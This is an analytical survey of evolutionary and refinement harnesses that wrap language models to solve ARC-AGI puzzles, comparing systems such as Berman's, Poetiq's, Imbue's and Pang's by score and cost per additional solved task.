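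The invented puzzle with the falling cells shows how combining parent programs can help. Suppose one program stacks cells properly but lets the 5 fall. Another keeps the 5 in place and lets cells rest on it, but loses a cell whenever two land on the same spot. The first gets pairs A and B right, and the second gets A and C right. A model that sees both programs could combine the first's stacking with the second's handling of the 5 to write a program that gets all three pairs right.

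A traditional genetic algorithm would combine them blindly, swapping pieces of code and changing instructions at random. Its feedback affects only the choice of parents. A language model can also read the list of wrong cells and make changes to fix them, so it can succeed with hundreds of programs where a blind search needs millions. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026) complain that systems of this kind are called "evolutionary" but are basically wrappers around a language model. The criticism is fair, since much of these systems' ability comes from the model.

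### Berman's first system: evolving Python

Jeremy Berman built two versions of the best-known of these systems. The first, from 2024, used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to ARC Prize, that model scored 14% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by itself and 53.6% with Berman's harness.

In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman ranks programs first by the number of demonstration pairs they reproduce exactly, then by the number of correct cells in the pairs they get wrong. The model begins by writing 50 programs. It writes another 200 only if none of them fits all the pairs, so an easy puzzle uses a small part of the budget. The ten best programs then get ten revisions each. In each of the next two generations, the five best get five revisions each.

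Ranking by score can discard the only program that solves a particular example. Berman illustrates this with an imaginary puzzle in which thirty programs solve the first two examples, one program solves the third, and none solves all three. If the ten best become parents, they all come from the thirty, and the search loses the program that solved the third example. Berman therefore ran a second track alongside the first. For each example, the harness picks the three programs that handle it best and puts them into a shared prompt, which asks the model for a program that combines their strengths. These pooled prompts are long, so they cost more, and models tend to attend less to each part of a long prompt. Berman points out that if a pooled prompt costs twice as much and raises accuracy by 30%, running the ordinary prompt twice as often may be better value.

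Together the two tracks produce up to 500 programs per puzzle. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, put the cost at about $29 per task, compared with about $400 for Greenblatt's system. Berman chose the number of generations in advance to stay within the contest's limits of twelve hours and $10,000. He later thought a better design would abandon families of programs that had stopped improving and start over when no family was making progress.

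### Berman's second system: evolving English

For the 2025 version, Berman switched to xAI's Grok 4 and had it write instructions in English. Berman explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that the rules in ARC-AGI-2 were often too complicated to express neatly in Python, and the resulting code was long and brittle. In English, one can write "extend each shape in the direction it points", but a program has to define what counts as a shape and how a shape points, and handle every odd case separately, such as two shapes that touch.

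Python can't run an English sentence, so the harness gives each instruction to another copy of the model, a sub-agent. The sub-agent treats a demonstration input as if it were the test and fills in the output grid as the instruction directs. The harness compares that grid with the correct one and gives partial credit for correct cells. The rest of the search is much like the first version, but far smaller:

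1. Grok 4 writes 30 instructions, and sub-agents try each of them on the demonstration pairs.
2. If none gets every pair right, the model revises each of the five best, with the wrong cells marked.
3. If that fails too, the model sees the five best instructions together and writes five new ones.

The third step isn't reliably better than the second, although it gives the model more information. Grok 4 writes long chains of thought, and on many puzzles, putting more than two instructions in one prompt pushed its response past the length limit.

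Feedback from a sub-agent is also less reliable than feedback from Python code, which does the same thing every time. A sub-agent may misapply a correct instruction or supply a step that the instruction left out. Suppose it carries out a correct instruction without error on 90% of grids. The instruction would then pass all three demonstration pairs only 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), so the harness would send more than a quarter of its correct instructions back for repair. A correct instruction that did pass would still produce a wrong test grid one time in ten. Berman's records of more than 100,000 chains of thought include cases where a model thought for 20 minutes and then confidently called an object symmetrical when it plainly wasn't. Evolution in English therefore needs a strong model both to write the instructions and to follow them. Trelis says in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing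 Python Code* that this approach did not work with models weaker than Grok 4.

The second system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per task, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The previous best on ARC-AGI-2 was 25%, and the best language models alone scored about 16%. The system used at most 40 candidates per puzzle, compared with up to 500 for the first system. But Berman had also replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, with Grok 4, which was, so the improvement can't be attributed to the switch to English.

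Other results suggest that English mattered less than the model. Eric Pang's evolutionary system, which wrote Python and kept a growing library of useful programs, scored 77.1% and 26.0% on the same two benchmarks that year. Imbue (2026) evolved Python with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and raised the model's score on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks from 12.1% to 34.0%. The coding agents that Frieder describes also wrote programs, and they reached 87.22% in 2026. Berman seems to have moved away from Python in 2025 largely because the models of the time had difficulty writing it.

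### Revising compared with drawing fresh samples

We can't tell from these scores whether revising programs over several generations improves the results. A system that writes 500 programs might do just as well if it wrote all 500 from scratch.

Berman tested this on 60 training puzzles, with 200 calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet per puzzle. A single generation of 200 programs solved 42 puzzles, and four generations of 50 solved 45. Berman took this as support for deeper searches, and pointed out that 19 of the 45 solutions came from the later generations, which leaves 26 for the first. But that count overstates the advantage of revision, because drawing more fresh samples also solves more puzzles. If the first 50 programs of the single-generation run also solved about 26, the remaining 150 solved about 16 more, compared with 19 for the 150 revisions.

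A difference of three puzzles could easily be luck. Even if the deeper search solved everything the shallow one did plus three more, two equally good searches that differed on three puzzles would split them that unevenly a quarter of the time. The searches were also allowed the same number of calls, but each revision took somewhat more compute than a first draft because its prompt included an earlier program and its errors.

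Greenblatt's figures favor revision much more strongly, perhaps partly because of when revision began. After 50 samples, fresh programs still solve new puzzles at a good rate, but after 5,000 they rarely do, and the pool contains many programs that are almost right. Berman saw similar near misses on several puzzles that only the deeper search solved, where the single-generation run had produced many programs that were wrong by one or two cells.

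Not all failures are near misses, though, and Moghe and Chin found that revision contributed almost nothing in one system. They used DeepSeek V3.2 with its extended reasoning switched off. Five "explorer" agents each study the demonstration pairs and describe the pattern in words. A "definer" reads all five descriptions and writes a Python program, which it can revise after seeing its errors, and the harness collects five such programs. The system solved 57.5% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, compared with 15.5% when the model answered directly. Removing the error feedback lowered the score by only 0.75 percentage points, while removing the scratchpad in which the definer reasons before writing lowered it by 5.75.

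The reason seems to be that the correct rule was usually missing from the pool. Moghe and Chin found that choosing programs by their score on the demonstration pairs already achieved about 95% of what perfect selection would have. The definer could revise a program repeatedly, but if all five explorers had inferred the wrong rule, it was still refining a wrong rule. Moghe and Chin therefore let the definer send out two new explorers, with a summary of what had gone wrong, whenever its program was failing badly. The score rose to 67.25%, and about three quarters of the puzzles that only the new version solved involved new explorers.

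This version cost $0.62 per task and the first cost $0.25, so this isn't an equal-budget comparison either. Drawing more programs from the same descriptions had almost stopped helping, so the extra spending alone probably doesn't explain the gain, though starting with more explorers might have produced some of it. The result also fits what Qiu and colleagues saw on ARC-AGI-2, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely improved its own first programs but considerably improved Gemini 3 Pro's.

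In ordinary programming, whether error feedback or fresh sampling helps more depends on the strength of the model. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) gave models either five successive attempts with error messages or five independent samples on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Stronger models gained more from the error messages, which they could interpret, while weaker models gained more from the variety of fresh samples. The independent samples also used a more random setting of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error messages. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) cites a similar 2024 finding by Olausson and colleagues that self-repair does not always beat new samples at the same budget.

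If the better choice depends on the puzzle, the model and the stage of the search, a fixed schedule like Berman's will often be wrong. A method called AB-MCTS instead decides at every step whether to write a new program or refine an existing one, using Thompson sampling, a standard technique for choosing among options of uncertain value. It estimates how well each option performs and how uncertain that estimate is, then draws a random value from each estimate's range and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with few trials has a wide range, so it still gets chosen occasionally, while one that has repeatedly performed poorly rarely does.

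Failed programs can also serve as training data. A program that gets a puzzle wrong still correctly implements some other rule, so a model can train on its inputs and outputs as a solved example of that rule. The prizewinning system SOAR does this. Barbadillo (2025), in *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, found that searching and training together beat searching alone for the same number of predictions per task, but Barbadillo's system solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

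### Genetic search from a small model's programs

In the systems above, a large language model writes every program, which makes it hard to say how much the search contributes. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (Dyachenko, 2026) separates the model's contribution from the search's by using a small model only at the start. The model is a compressed version of Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters and its reasoning mode switched off. It answers four prompts per puzzle, which ask for a plan in words, a choice of operations, settings for those operations, and finally complete programs.

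It doesn't write Python. Dyachenko designed a small language in which a program is a row of 20 "genes", each consisting of an operation and five numbers:

$$g_i = [\text{op}, a, b, c, d, e], \qquad i = 1, \dots, 20$$

The language has 41 operations, and each accepts any permitted numbers, so a random change can make a program useless but can never make it crash. That is hard to guarantee for Python. However, many ARC rules cannot be written in this language.

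The genetic search keeps two islands of 4,000 programs that never exchange members. The model's programs make up 40% of each island, and the rest are random programs limited to the operations allowed for that task. To choose a parent, the search draws two programs and keeps the one with the higher score, which is the share of correct cells. A child takes each of its 20 genes from either parent at random, and the best 2% of programs pass unchanged into the next generation. The search stops at the first program that reproduces every demonstration pair, or after 200 generations or ten minutes. It runs at most 1.6 million programs (8,000 × 200) on a puzzle, without calling the model again.

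The model's own programs solved 2 of 60 puzzles, and evolution solved 4 more, after 22, 35, 50 and 80 generations. For three other puzzles, the search ended with a program that fit every demonstration pair but failed the test. Two of those programs appeared later than any of the correct ones, in generations 102 and 162. This is consistent with a long search eventually finding a program that fits three or so examples by accident, though the numbers are tiny.

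The published settings make mutation extremely rare. A gene has a 0.09% chance of mutating, and each of the six values in a mutating gene has a 0.5% chance of changing. Across 8,000 programs, about four values change per generation. If those rates are correct, the search does little more than reshuffle the genes it started with, and a gene that was missing at the start will probably stay missing. The language model would then have supplied the useful genes, and the search would have found the right combination of them.

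Dyachenko also tried starting from random programs alone, but this never produced a program that fit all the pairs. In three of these runs the best programs got 80%, 83% and 94% of the cells right, but simply copying the input can score as high. Dyachenko concedes that the test is incomplete. According to the paper's introduction, the unseeded search solved none of the 60 tasks, but the fuller description mentions only tasks that the combined system had solved, and the settings changed along the way. Starting from random programs was also a severe disadvantage with so little mutation. The experiment makes it likely that the small model contributed something essential, but doesn't show how much.

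The experiment may also not have used the puzzles Dyachenko describes, which are the first 60 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, in order of identifier. The identifiers are hexadecimal, so the first half of the set should run to about 7f. But all nine that the paper lists begin between 00 and 11, and two of them, 017c7c7b and 025d127b, are training tasks from ARC-AGI-1. The experiment probably used the ARC-AGI-2 training set, which has 1,000 tasks, many of them older and easier. The rise from 2 to 6 is still meaningful because both figures come from the same puzzles, but the 10% score shouldn't be compared with other systems' scores on ARC-AGI-2.

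### Search without a neural network

AlexNot, a program by Case and Danger, solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks without a neural network. It evolves candidate programs using hand-written pattern-matchers that recognise things like movement, counting, and whether two things are the same. The pattern-matchers steer the search toward changes that might work, as the language model does in Berman's systems.

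AlexNot's score also differs from the ones above, because it rewards programs for compressing the examples. In the usual form of this idea, the best program *p* for the data *D* is the one with the smallest total

$$L(p) + L(D \mid p)$$

where *L*(*p*) is the length of the program in bits and *L*(*D* | *p*) is the number of further bits needed to correct its mistakes. The second term counts against a program that is short only because it does very little. The total also gives a way to weigh programs against each other. If each bit halves a program's probability, one that is ten bits shorter overall is about a thousand times as probable. AlexNot can thus return a range of answers with rough probabilities, whereas Dyachenko's search submits the first program that fits.

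The score is equivalent to solving 16 of the 120 tasks, with 30 seconds of processor time per task. Case and Danger compare it with the top three scores of the 2025 contest, which ranged from 12.64% to 24.03% on the private set, and estimate that AlexNot cost less than a five-thousandth as much. The comparison somewhat favors AlexNot, because anyone can study the public tasks while designing a solver. But ARC Prize had removed the tasks that simple brute-force search could solve, so AlexNot's score does not come from those.

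Selection also helps somewhat in systems with no learned components. Favole and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by Fischer and colleagues to evolve programs in a language of image operations. Evolution solved a few of the test tasks, while random search in the same language solved none.

The way a program describes a grid heavily affects what these searches can find. Moving a shape takes one operation if the shape is represented as a single object, but many if it is represented as separate cells. Two green blocks that touch at a corner are one object if diagonal contact counts and two if it doesn't, and the right rule varies by puzzle. In most systems of this kind, a person chooses the rules beforehand. Favole and colleagues' solver, FairlySymbolic, evolves the description together with the program. It also scores a wrong output by comparing the number, colour, shape and position of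 its objects with those in the correct grid, so a slightly misplaced shape earns credit that it might not get if the score only counted matching cells.

All of these systems rely on some kind of knowledge, though it need not be learned by a model. People wrote down the knowledge AlexNot uses, while the language model in Berman's systems acquired it from training. Greenblatt likewise argues that choosing the best of 6,000 sampled programs can work only if the model's guesses are already close to the right program, since choosing from 6,000 random Python programs would fail. Greenblatt takes this as evidence that GPT-4o does some real learning from the examples in its prompt, contrary to Chollet's view that such models learn nothing after training.

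Hand-written and learned knowledge also seem to cover somewhat different puzzles. AlexNot runs through all 240 hidden contest tasks in under five minutes of the twelve hours allowed, so Case and Danger used the remaining time to run NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. Together, the two systems scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

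## Refinement harnesses around commercial models

Berman's second system used far fewer candidates than the first, probably in part because Grok 4 considers and rejects many ideas in its chain of thought before it answers. A harness around such a model adds a second layer of refinement to the internal one, which the company that sells the model controls. Anyone with an account can build such a harness.

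### Refinement inside the chain of thought

The length of a chain of thought is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is. Gemini 3 Deep Think's 138,000 tokens went on a puzzle, task 4cd1b7b2, that Gemini 3 Pro solved in 96. According to ARC Prize, heavier reasoning modes tend to write more even where the task doesn't require it. (The count alone doesn't reveal whether Deep Think wrote one very long chain or many parallel ones.)

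Across a whole set of puzzles, longer thinking improves accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, solved 22.8% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at its low effort setting and 42.4% at its highest, according to ARC Prize measurements cited in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). The gains eventually level off. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that require combining several facts. The model answered 37% correctly with a thinking budget of 100 tokens, 70% with 2,000, and 69% with 10,000.

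Chollet and colleagues call a chain of thought a program, meaning that it turns one latent state (the network's internal numbers) into another. This is certainly true in a loose sense, because every word a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, but it is just as true of the puzzle itself or any other text in the prompt.

The claim is more interesting if "program" means what it meant for Berman's instructions, which state a rule that a sub-agent can carry out on any grid. A chain of thought seldom has that form. It mixes guesses about the rule with attempts to solve one test grid and revisions of both. Chollet and colleagues quote a passage from the model QwQ 32B that contains a guess that each input row may appear three times in the output and a question about how that fits with the rest, then breaks off to examine the third output row. This resembles the notes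 a programmer might make while writing and hand-checking a program, where the program itself would be only a few lines near the end.

The token counts for task 4cd1b7b2 support this reading. If the whole chain were the program, Deep Think's program would be more than 1,400 times as long as Gemini 3 Pro's for the same rule. It seems more natural to say that both systems found a short program and that Deep Think searched for longer, or kept checking after it had found one. The two readings could be tested on a task with two test inputs by giving a fresh copy of the model the chain written for the first input and asking for the second output. If the chain works as a program, the copy should be able to produce that output without any new reasoning about the rule.

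Even if a chain of thought is mostly search, a harness can add more than extra search on ARC puzzles, because they come with solved examples on which the software can test an answer. Splitting the thinking among several calls doesn't help by itself. In the experiments of *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, which used questions without such examples, a single model did better than teams of agents with the same number of thinking tokens.

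### How Poetiq's harness works

The best-known harness of this kind came from the start-up Poetiq in November 2025. Poetiq has released the Python code, which lets anyone with access to Gemini 3 reproduce its results with that model on the public tasks. The harness doesn't train or alter the model.

The loop closely resembles the one in the invented puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes a process in which a prompt gets the model to write code for the task, and the harness runs the code, checks it and has the errors fixed. Asking for code makes the answer testable, because if the model just typed out the test grid, the harness would have nothing to compare it with.

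The harness runs several such loops independently and combines their results. Imbue, which took its first prompts partly from Poetiq's, says Poetiq chooses among them by consensus. Like Greenblatt's repeated sampling, this helps on puzzles the model solves only some of the time, but not on those it never solves. ARC Prize describes the benefit of such harnesses as greater reliability, and adds that the model still needs to know the domain.

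The last part is the stopping rule, which Poetiq calls self-auditing. The system decides when it has a satisfactory solution, so easy puzzles cost less. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* reports that it makes fewer than two requests per problem on average. The version that ARC Prize verified cost about 38 times as much per task as Gemini 3 Pro alone, so it must have made more, unless its requests were extraordinarily long. The fewer-than-two figure may describe a cheaper configuration, or one of the parallel runs.

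Because the harness runs outside the model, it is easy to switch to a new model. Poetiq had its harness working with Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 within hours of their release. Adapting a harness to a different task is harder. When a critic objected that the solver was specific to ARC-AGI, Poetiq agreed that it was specialised but said the larger system behind it was meant for general use. ARC Prize also considered the harnesses of 2025 domain-specific, though it thought tools such as GEPA and DSPy could produce more general ones wherever a verifier exists.

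### What one more solved puzzle costs

On the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, ARC Prize verified a rise from 31% at $0.81 per task for Gemini 3 Pro alone to 54% at $31 per task with Poetiq's harness. Dividing cost by score gives $2.61 per solved task without the harness and $57 with it. That average conceals the price of the improvement, because the model could already solve more than half of those tasks for 81 cents each. The price of each additional solved task is

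$$\frac{c_1 - c_0}{s_1 - s_0} = \frac{31 - 0.81}{0.54 - 0.31} \approx \$131$$

where *c* is the cost per task, *s* is the share of tasks solved, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the model without and with the harness. On a set of 120 tasks, that means spending about $3,600 more to solve about 28 more. TechTalks gives the cost more exactly as $30.57, which lowers the price to $129.

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which also spends more on each puzzle, was worse value at the time. It scored 45% at $77.16 per task. Compared again with Gemini 3 Pro, each additional task solved cost about $545, four times as much as with Poetiq. This is some evidence that, for puzzles with solved examples, money was better spent on running and repairing code than on longer reasoning. However, Deep Think is a general product, while Poetiq built its solver for these puzzles.

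The price also depends on the base model. Poetiq reported that its harness reached about the same accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 for roughly $60 per task. Claude alone scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, so each additional task solved with the harness would have cost about $350.

These comparisons are valid only when both scores come from the same set of tasks. In November 2025 Poetiq announced a score above 60% on the public set, and the verified score on the semi-private set was 54%, although the two systems may not have been identical. Poetiq had warned that many of the underlying models do much worse on semi-private tasks. A month later it reported 75% on the public set with GPT-5.2 for less than $8 per task. Subtracting GPT-5.2's semi-private score from that 75% would not show how much the harness contributed.

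The later run shows how the two layers can substitute for each other. Poetiq found that GPT-5.2 was cheaper per task at its highest reasoning setting than at the one below, and thinks this is likely because the model reached correct answers sooner. Longer thinking within each call may therefore have reduced the number of calls.

Whether 54% is better than human performance depends on the estimate of human performance. The Decoder gives the average human score on ARC-AGI-2 as 60%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates 53% or lower from the published test data, in which, on average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who attempted each semi-private task solved it.

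### Which parts of a harness are worth paying for

Poetiq's before-and-after scores don't divide the gain among prompts, repairs, parallel runs and voting. Moghe and Chin came closer to doing this with their much cheaper harnesses on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. They kept the model fixed (DeepSeek V3.2 with its extended reasoning off) and built up the software around it in stages:

| What the system does | Attempts | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
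|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the grid at once | 1 | 15.50% | $0.002 |
| Writes out its reasoning, then the grid | 1 | 30.00% | $0.004 |
| Five explorers, then one of five programs at random | 1 | 46.40% | – |
| Five explorers, then the best of five programs | 1 | 54.75% | $0.25 |
| The same | 2 | 57.50% | $0.25 |
| The same, with new explorers when a program fails | 2 | 67.25% | $0.62 |

The cheapest improvement comes from the inner layer. The second row differs only in making the model fill in a reasoning field before the answer field, with no test and no second call. This nearly doubles the score for a fifth of a cent, or about 1.4 cents for each additional task solved.

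The explorers and programs then add 24.75 points at about $1 per additional task, and the new explorers add 9.75 points at $3.80. The program-writing agent's scratchpad accounts for about a third of the first harness's cost, and each task it adds costs about $1.40. All these prices are far below Poetiq's $131, but the puzzles are easier and the model started from a much lower score.

Running the programs on the demonstration pairs helps here mainly in choosing among them, which adds more than 8 points over a random pick. Repair added almost nothing, but this is weak evidence about long loops like Poetiq's, because the harness tried to repair each program at most once, and only if the program already got at least half of the pairs right.

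One of their puzzles, task 3a301edc, shows why there can be so little to repair. The solver has to draw a new border around a set of nested shapes. The border's thickness depends on the shape of the innermost region, but in all five demonstrations it also fits an arithmetic formula based on gaps and colour numbers. All five programs in the first harness used the formula. They reproduced every demonstration, so the harness had no error to report, but they drew the test border one cell too thick.

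In the second harness, one of the five program-writing agents asked for new explorers. It listed the ideas that had failed and asked whether it mattered if the inner region was square. The new explorers found the geometric rule, although the agent had gotten some of the gap sizes wrong in its request. The harness then merged programs that predicted the same test grid, so the four agents that had stayed with the formula used only one of the two attempts.

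Asking for new ideas can also waste money. About two thirds of the second harness's 1,983 program-writing runs ended when a program fit every pair. Another quarter hit the limit of 15 steps after producing an average of 4.6 programs, none of which reproduced a single pair. Moghe and Chin identify these runs as the main source of cost, so a rule that ended hopeless runs sooner might save a good deal.

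The exact figures warrant caution because Moghe and Chin chose their main configuration using results on the same 400 tasks, and they estimate that a repeated run could differ by about two points. They also compare their cost of $0.25 per task with the $29 that Berman's first system needed for a similar score. Berman used an older model and a different set of tasks, so the difference in cost isn't entirely due to the software.

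A harness may also partly make up for something the model could do itself. Poetiq claims more than 40% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks at less than a cent per task, using GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model. With extended reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V3.2 needed a good deal of outside software to do better than that. Switching it off was sensible because Moghe and Chin wanted to isolate the effect of the software, but someone who only wanted cheap answers would probably have turned reasoning on first.

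### Imbue's evolver and Confluence Lab

By February 2026 the best models could solve most of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks without help. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a harness that still improved on their results. The harness runs an evolutionary search over Python programs, starting from one that returns its input unchanged. A quarter of the time, it shows the model three parent programs instead of one and asks it to combine them. It stops when two programs pass a target score, or after 16 rounds, and submits the two best-scoring answers that differ.

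Several details are meant to keep the search from settling on one idea. The harness randomly prompts the model for either a small correction or a complete reinterpretation. A new program joins the population only if its output differs from its parent's on at least one grid, which keeps out trivial rewrites. The model also has to explain the rule in words before writing code. Imbue tried evolving the verbal rules alone, as Berman had done, but found no significant gain and a large increase in cost.

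The score has three parts:

$$F = 0.90\,C + 0.07\,T + 0.03\,S$$

Here *C* measures how well the program reproduces the demonstration outputs. Imbue scales it so that copying the input scores 0.2 and an almost perfect grid scores just under 0.9, and a bonus brings an exact match to 1. This scaling removes most of the credit a program would otherwise get for cells that the rule leaves unchanged. *S* rewards short code with few fixed numbers and colours. *T* is a reasoning model's judgement of how well the program will transfer to the test inputs.

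In task 1ae2feb7, for example, each demonstration has a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. One test input has a yellow line that doesn't span the grid, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for a red line fits the demonstrations perfectly but fails the test. Suppose this program scores zero for transfer, so its first two terms total 0.90. A second program gets one cell wrong in one of three demonstrations but transfers perfectly. If *C* averages over the demonstrations, the second program scores about 0.87 + 0.07 = 0.94 and ranks higher. This addresses the weakness that made Moghe and Chin's first harness fail, which was that all the wrong programs had perfect scores. But *T* is a model's estimate, and Imbue gives no figures for the search without *T*.

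With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the evolver raised the public-set score from 88.1% to 95.1%, at $8.71 per task. In the same week, another developer, Confluence Lab, reported 97.9% at $11.77. The two scores differ by only three or four puzzles out of 120, so the gap could be due to luck. Neither score is comparable to Poetiq's verified 54%. Imbue submitted its system for testing on the semi-private tasks, but ARC Prize had paused evaluations of new community entries.

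### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

The evolver added 27 points to a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, and only 7 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. That looks like a harness losing its usefulness, but a model that starts at 88.1% has only 11.9 points left to gain. There are two common ways of allowing for this ceiling. If *p* is the share of tasks solved before and *q* the share solved after, the share of failures that the harness removes is

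$$\frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

and the factor by which it multiplies the odds of solving a task (solved tasks divided by unsolved ones) is

$$\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}$$

| Base model and harness | Task set | Before | After | Points gained | Failures removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, Imbue | Public | 12.1% | 34.0% | 21.9 | 25% | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Imbue | Public | 34.0% | 61.4% | 27.4 | 42% | 3.1 |
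| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Imbue | Public | 88.1% | 95.1% | 7.0 | 59% | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Poetiq | Semi-private | 31% | 54% | 23 | 33% | 2.6 |

Imbue's evolver works better with stronger models when measured by the share of failures removed, but somewhat worse when measured by the odds. The right measure depends on why the remaining failures happen. A harness should remove a large share of a strong model's failures if they are mostly slips that the model would avoid on another try, but removing even a small share is an achievement if the model fails because some puzzles are beyond it. These figures aren't enough to decide which measure is right, but most of the drop from 27 points to 7 is clearly due to the ceiling.

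*PoTRE* (2026) found the same pattern with a harness in which several agents reason in different ways and another combines their answers. On 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the harness solved 46 with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 35 for the best single agent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it solved 94, compared with 89 for the best single agent. The gain fell from eleven tasks to five, but as a share of the best single agent's failures it rose slightly, from 13% to 16%.

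Models with similar starting scores can also gain very different amounts from the same harness. Moghe and Chin tested DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on a subset of 99 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. DeepSeek's score rose from 15% when answering directly to 70% with the full harness, while Qwen's rose from 17% to 55%.

The ceiling matters to a buyer and shouldn't be corrected away, because it limits how many more tasks the evolver can solve. Even if we count the evolver's whole cost as extra, each additional task solved costs about $9 with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with up to $124 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A better model can also be worth more than the evolver. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 88.1% of the public tasks by itself, while Gemini 3 Flash solves 61.4% with the evolver.

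### Whether the loops moved behind the API

In December 2025, ARC Prize expected model companies to eventually build general refinement techniques into their own products. This would move the techniques "behind the API", the interface through which outside software sends requests to a commercial model. ARC Prize also expected specialised knowledge and verifiers outside the model to keep producing the highest scores on particular tasks.

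Scores without an outside harness rose very quickly after that. These are results on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, with Poetiq's for comparison:

| System | Reported | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | December 2025 | 54% | $30.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 54.2% | – |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, new version | February 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
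| Qwen3.8-27B | November 2026 | 42.4% | $0.45 |

GPT-5.2 Pro matched Poetiq's harness in the same month that ARC Prize verified the harness's score. In a comparison by IntuitionLabs, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.1, scored 17.6% and the standard version of GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, a larger gain than Poetiq achieved with Gemini 3 Pro. By February, Deep Think scored far higher than the harness at less than half the cost, though its previous version had scored lower than the harness and cost more.

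This fits the forecast but doesn't prove it. A closed model's score could also rise because the company trained it better or trained it on more puzzles of this type, and outsiders can't easily tell these causes apart. Qwen3.8-27B is more informative because its weights are open, so its score doesn't depend on hidden software. It beat Gemini 3 Pro's 31% at about half the cost, using only its own chain of thought to refine its answers.

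In that case, the refinement moved into the model's weights, which is a stronger result than a company running a loop on its servers. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes one way this can happen. A developer has a model attempt many puzzles, keeps only the chains of thought that end in exactly the right grid, and trains the model on those. The model learns to write the kind of reasoning that tends to pass this outside test. But the test isn't run when the model answers a new puzzle, so it can't catch a particular mistake as Poetiq's harness can.

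The forecast also came true more literally. The two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, which retain the model's reasoning and condense its history, are options in OpenAI's own API. Developers no longer have to write that part of a harness themselves.

ARC Prize also expected specialised software to keep producing the best scores, and so far it has. On the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, Imbue and Confluence Lab both improved on the strongest model then available through an API. A purpose-built system also won the 2026 contest, with a score of 91.25%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. The software around the model still made a large difference in September 2026, but by then OpenAI was writing that software for its own model.

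## What a loop can carry from one task to the next

Most of the loops described so far start every puzzle from scratch. A loop may need dozens of calls to find the rule that coloured cells fall until something stops them, and if the next puzzle also involves falling cells, it has to find the rule again. To avoid this, a developer can have the system store programs or notes, retrain the model on its earlier attempts, or revise the prompts and software around the model. How much this helps depends on what the tasks have in common. Two ARC puzzles may share only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, whereas the levels of a single game share most of their rules.

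### Pang's library of programs

Eric Pang's 2025 system stores whole Python programs. Pang's write-up, in the code repository *arc_agi*, describes a library that starts empty and grows by one program at a time. For each puzzle, the system goes through these steps:

1. Run every program in the library on the demonstration pairs, which takes no calls to the language model.
2. Score each program by adding the share of pairs it reproduces exactly to its average share of correct cells.
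3. Draw two programs at random, with better odds for higher scores.
4. Show the model the puzzle, the two programs and the cells they got wrong, and ask for something better.
5. Add the best of the new programs to the library, even if it doesn't solve the puzzle.

Pang first ran the system on the 1,000 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2, asking for one program per task. Some calls timed out or returned invalid code, so the library ended up with 538 programs. On the semi-private tasks, Grok 4 then wrote five programs per task in each of two rounds. The table compares the results with those of Grok 4 alone and of Berman's second system, which used the same model but carried nothing between tasks. The costs for Pang's system and for Grok 4 come from Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*.

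| System | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 alone | 66.7% | $1.01 | 16.0% | – |
| Pang | 77.1% | $2.56 | 26.0% | $3.97 |
| Berman, second system | 79.6% | $8.42 | 29.4% | – |

On ARC-AGI-1, Pang's system cost about $15 for each task it added to Grok 4's score, compared with about $57 for Berman's. The library may not be the reason for the lower cost, because Pang's system also gave the model ten tries and a list of wrong cells, which would have helped without any stored programs. In the second round, the library already contained the program the model had written for the same task in the first, so some of the apparent reuse was the model revising its earlier program.

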